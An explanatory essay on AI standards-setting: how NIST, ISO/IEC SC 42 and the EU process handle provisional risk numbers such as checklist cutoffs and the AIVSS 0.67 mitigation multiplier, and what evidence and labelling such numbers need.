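NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) sorts possible topics into three groups by how urgently the world needs a standard, how much international involvement would help, how much a timely standard would achieve, and how much scientific groundwork exists. Terminology, testing methods and risk management are in the top group, "urgently needed and ready for standardization". Audits against other standards are in the middle group, and methods for explaining AI decisions in the last. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (March 2026) still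 uses the same groups.

Two remarks in the plan matter more to someone with a scored checklist than the groups do. NIST says that measuring how well mitigations work may need more research before it can be standardised. AIVSS, OWASP's score for flaws in AI agents, already expresses that quantity as a multiplier. NIST also says that organisations need more foundational work on determining and applying their risk tolerances, and a cutoff is a risk tolerance written as a number. Both topics are in the top group, so a drafter who reads only the group's title would think they were ready to standardise.

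NIST acknowledged that it sorted the topics by judgement. It added that the field would benefit from a rigorous way to tell when a topic is ready, and that people were already working on one.

NIST is drafting guidance on some of the missing methods. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until the end of March 2026, starts from the observation that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only starting to emerge. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February. Uplift is how much access to a model changes what people can do, and researchers usually measure it by comparing people with and without the model. An impact study of a checklist has the same design, so agreed methods for measuring uplift would also help people who test checklists.

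The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence" and means AI. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Some agencies were still using "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

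The change makes numbers harder to trace because anyone following a citation now has to search under both names and both numbering systems. NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning, for example, was AI 100-2, and the draft that NIST (2026) announced on 9 November is SP 2400-102. "Superintelligence" also usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's, so a checklist that cites an "SI" document should state that the document covers ordinary AI systems too. Otherwise a lender with a simple scoring model could reasonably conclude that the document does not apply to it.

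### ISO's votes

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. Each country has one member body, such as the American National Standards Institute for the United States. A country can register as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observer. Outside organisations with liaison status can comment but not vote.

| Stage | How the project moves on | Where evidence can enter |
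|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote agree, and at least four or five commit experts | The proposer justifies the need for a standard |
| Working draft | The experts agree among themselves | Experts may bring studies |
| Committee draft (optional) | The member bodies comment until they reach consensus | Comments |
| Enquiry, 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against | Each vote against needs a technical reason |
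| Final approval, 8 weeks (skipped if the enquiry led to no technical changes) | The same majorities | Objections wait for the next review |
| Review, at least every five years | Members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw | Experience of using the standard |

If 30 participating members vote at the enquiry stage and nobody else does, a draft with 20 votes in favour and 10 against has the required two-thirds majority but fails because a third of the votes are negative. With 23 in favour and 7 against, it passes.

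ISO doesn't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without a technical reason. A country that thinks a multiplier of 0.67 is unfounded therefore has to justify voting no, while a country that accepts the number doesn't have to justify voting yes, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A committee can correct this by agreeing at the outset that "nobody has produced evidence for this value" counts as a technical reason.

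ISO's general principle about evidence is that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. It appears in a note to ISO's definition of a standard, which Lane (2026) quotes in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST. "Experience" is broad enough to cover a panel's opinion, and "should" makes the note a recommendation.

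ISO also publishes lighter documents, which suit provisional numbers better than a full standard does:

- **A Technical Report** gives information and cannot contain requirements.
- **A Technical Specification** can contain requirements. ISO uses it when a technology is still developing or when members cannot yet agree on a full standard. The committee reviews it within three years and normally converts or withdraws it after six.
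- **A Publicly Available Specification** meets an urgent need. A simple majority of the committee's voting members can approve it, and the three-year and six-year limits apply here as well.

SC 42 used this option in 2022, when it published its methods for assessing machine-learning classifiers as a Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213. A full International Standard has no such limit, since members can confirm it every five years indefinitely.

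The reviews provide little evidence of whether a number works. NIST notes that most standards bodies do not track the effects of their standards, and at best count sales and downloads. Lane finds that no formal or shared method exists for measuring whether developing a standard promotes innovation and trust. Lane proposes planning the evaluation from the start, with a comparison group and measurements taken before the standard is published. For a checklist, this means counting rollbacks and incidents before publication, because nobody can reconstruct a reliable baseline afterwards.

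### Standards that leave the numbers to users

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard that sets out how an organisation should run its AI work, as ISO 9001 does for quality. An organisation must define its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its AI systems against them, treat the risks and keep records. Under NIST's framework, organisations are likewise meant to determine and document their risk tolerances, and NIST states that it does not prescribe any.

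Not setting a single cutoff is partly a sound decision, because a bank and a games studio face different harms and one cutoff would serve at least one of them badly. It also reflects a lack of measurement. NIST says process frameworks are especially important while the field lacks the metrics for performance standards. As of June 2024, only 3 of SC 42's 28 published projects and 4 of the 33 in progress focused on measurement, and none dealt with measuring how deployed systems affect society.

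A company that wants a certificate still needs numbers, so it uses whatever numbers it can find. Suppose one company adopts the three-item checklist with a cutoff of 3, and a competitor uses a cutoff of 5. An auditor can certify both, because both defined criteria and followed them. A customer who sees the two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may assume that the companies review the same kinds of system, although an internet-facing chatbot with medical records goes to the board at only one of them.

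ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to design its risk assessments so that repeated assessments can produce consistent, valid and comparable results. Under this clause, an auditor could ask to see two reviewers' separate scores for the same 20 systems. If the reviewers disagree about which systems need review, the organisation has not met the clause, whatever its cutoff. Validity is harder to enforce because the standard does not name an outcome to test against.

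SC 42 may eventually supply part of what is needed to test a cutoff. NIST says one of its staff is editing ISO/IEC 25870, a planned common data format for reporting AI incidents. Companies that recorded incidents in this format could pool them for the test.

### Late European standards

The EU's AI Act depends on standards more heavily than American law does. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers define in advance, and the Act does not set the values. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the supporting standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

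In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. One lets a draft that passes its enquiry vote skip the separate final vote and go straight to publication. This saves months but removes a chance to object to changes the drafters made after the enquiry. The bodies could reduce this problem by presenting any number added after the enquiry as an example, not a requirement.

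ISO/IEC 42001 cannot simply serve as the quality management standard for the EU AI Act, because it is mainly about risks to an organisation and its objectives, while the Act is about people's health, safety and rights. The European standards bodies therefore drafted their own. A finished standard gives providers a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can write common specifications itself.

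The delay has moved the law's own dates.

| High-risk systems | Original start of duties | Start under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties until a set time after it had confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with fixed dates as the latest possible start. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to use the fixed dates instead. The timetable has already changed once, so providers should check the current consolidated Act before planning around these dates. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it also puts pressure on drafters to publish a number whether or not anyone has tested it.

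### Whether to act on a weak number

NIST warns in its plan that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Numbers can also stay in use after the reasons for them are gone. For example, FIRST replaced the CVSS formula but kept the 4.0 boundary, and federal agencies took 48 years to start withdrawing the four-fifths rule.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting for more evidence can also do harm. The available evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Industries that want to avoid regulation have often asked for more research.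 The paper quotes a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk reports and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They defend compute thresholds for this reason. If a threshold only requires a developer to register a model, the worst result of a badly chosen number is some unnecessary paperwork.

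The people Casper and colleagues criticise are closer to this position than the tone of the debate suggests. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, and registration hardly fits that description. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 did not disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect, which is a good reason to read the article carefully but does not refute it.

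Casper and colleagues' distinction between process and substantive rules is less stable for a scored checklist than their argument requires. A cutoff of 3 is a process rule when it makes a team fill in a form, but it becomes a substantive rule when a customer refuses to buy anything that scores higher. CVSS scores described severity until payment-card companies started failing merchants for a score of 4.0, and FIRST, which maintains CVSS, had no say. Drafters who justify a poorly supported number because it only triggers paperwork therefore need to write that limit into the text, though they can't enforce it on people who copy the number.

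Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would let private standards bodies make most decisions about when a number is ready. They compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice. They argue that engineers who build the technology learn about changes before regulators do, that voluntary standards can compete with each other, and that companies can use one standard in many countries. Their example of law falling behind technology is the compute threshold, which DeepSeek's cheaper training methods undermined within months.

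They acknowledge that a body in which civil society groups make up 15 per cent of the participants could declare consensus on a text that most of those groups oppose. They suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders. They also warn against standardising too early, citing ISO itself. In the 1980s ISO designed a complete set of networking standards in advance, with the backing of many governments. The engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force approved protocols only after seeing working versions, and the internet runs on their protocols.

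That story is better evidence for testing before approval than for choosing private bodies over public ones, since ISO is also private. ISO projects usually take 18 to 36 months, which is not obviously faster than a regulator. Mueller and Yoo's strongest point for checklist drafters is the engineers' rule. For a checklist, the equivalent of a working protocol is that several organisations have already used it on real systems and recorded the disagreements between raters.

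The harm from a weak number depends largely on whether anyone can change it later. Suppose a provisional cutoff would prevent four serious incidents a year across an industry, and three years of research would find a better one that prevents six.

| Policy | Incidents prevented in 5 years | Incidents prevented in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait three years for the better cutoff | 12 | 102 |
| Adopt the provisional cutoff and never revise it | 20 | 80 |
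| Adopt it now and replace it after three years | 24 | 114 |

Over the first nine years, adopting a number at once is better than waiting, even if the number never changes. After that, the locked-in error does more harm than the delay would have. Adopting the number and later replacing it is best over both periods, but only if the committee does replace it and somebody pays for the research in the meantime. The table is also based on the assumption that the provisional cutoff does some good. If teams below the cutoff drop checks they used to make, as mortgage lenders did above a credit score of 620, the cutoff could prevent nothing or do harm, and then waiting is better.

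### Matching a number's status to its evidence

ISO's drafting rules already distinguish requirements, marked by "shall", from recommendations, marked by "should". They also allow informative annexes, which nobody has to follow. The table adds a condition to each status, and each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

| Status | Minimum evidence | Suitable place |
|---|---|---|
| Example only | A record of who chose the number and why | Informative annex, Technical Report, worked example in NIST guidance |
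| Optional guidance | Separate raters mostly put the same cases on the same side of the cutoff; the largest and smallest inputs give sensible results; experts estimated the value before seeing it | A "should" in a standard, or NIST guidance |
| Requirement with an expiry date | A test against outcomes in at least one setting, or a serious harm that cannot wait; the duty is cheap and easy to reverse; someone has the money and the duty to collect outcomes | A "shall" in a Technical Specification, or a rule with a sunset clause |
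| Firm requirement | The unchanged number works in several new settings; an accountable body chose the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms; an impact study shows that using the score helps | A "shall" in an International Standard, or a law |

The requirements in the last row are roughly what doctors expect of a decision rule at the highest of their four evidence levels. Few AI numbers will meet them soon. The three-item checklist would start as an example, and a trade association could make it optional guidance within a few months, since testing agreement between raters does not require any incidents.

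Most of the argument will be about the requirement with an expiry date. The exception for urgent harm is necessary, because otherwise nobody could set a number for a danger that has not yet occurred, and compute thresholds would never qualify. It is also the easiest condition to abuse, so a committee that invokes it should write down the harm and what it expects to happen if it waits. The committee should also decide in advance what happens on the expiry date. If the number stays in force until somebody objects, the date has little effect. It is better for the number to revert to guidance unless members vote to renew it on new evidence. Duties such as assessing every system and recording the result can continue, so companies still have a rule to follow.

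NIST can use only the first two rows, because its guidance is voluntary. Regulators and customers can still turn NIST's examples into pass marks, even if the text warns against doing so.

### What to print next to the number

People reuse a number without the report that came with it, so its explanation has to appear in the same table cell or data format field. The explanation must state where the number came from, which tests it has passed or failed, what will trigger a review, and who may change it.

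Companies may resist printing "nobody has tested this". Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to staff not to record dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the record in court. They conclude that regulators should require everyone to document dangers. The same reasoning applies to a standards body. If its template requires every drafter to fill in the field for tests, an honest entry doesn't make one number look worse than the others.

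The fourth fact needs some care at ISO, where changing a number normally means another round of votes. ISO has a quicker arrangement for lists that change often, such as the currency codes in ISO 4217, which a maintenance agency updates without a new edition of the standard. Weights are more contentious than currency codes, so an agency maintaining them would have to take public comments and publish its reasons. Contracts should also state which version applies. A contract that cites a dated version keeps the old number until the parties renegotiate, while one that cites the latest version can change a supplier's obligations as soon as a new version is published.

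AIVSS multiplies a flaw's score by 0.67 if the agent has strong mitigation. Under the table above, that value is only an example. Its origin is documented, but it fails the check on extreme inputs, and there is no published test of whether assessors agree on which controls are "strong". A note for the next version could read:

| Part of the note | Wording |
|---|---|
| Status | Example only. Do not use in release gates, audits or contracts. |
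| Origin | The drafters agreed on 0.67 for version 0.8 (March 2026). They did not estimate it from data. |
| Meaning | Of 100 attacks that succeed against an agent without controls, about 67 would succeed against the same agent with strong controls. |
| Tests | Arithmetic only. No flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so none can be rated High. No test of agreement between assessors or of attack results. |
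| Review trigger | Results of 100 comparable test attacks from at least five organisations, or 31 December 2027, whichever comes first. |
| Who may change it | The AIVSS project's leaders, after 60 days of public comment, in a new numbered version that also gives the old value. |

The meaning given here for the 0.67 multiplier is a proposal. OWASP might prefer another, because the multiplier applies to a severity score, and strong controls might limit the damage from an attack without making it less likely to succeed. But until the drafters choose a meaning, no result could show that 0.67 is wrong.

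Under the proposed meaning, 100 attacks are enough for a useful first test. If the true success rate is 67 per cent, between 58 and 76 attacks will succeed about 19 times in 20. If strong controls stop half of the attacks, fewer than 58 will succeed more than nine times in ten. Attacks by one team on one product tend to succeed or fail together, so the trigger requires several organisations. OWASP would also have to change its report format to accept values below 0.67.
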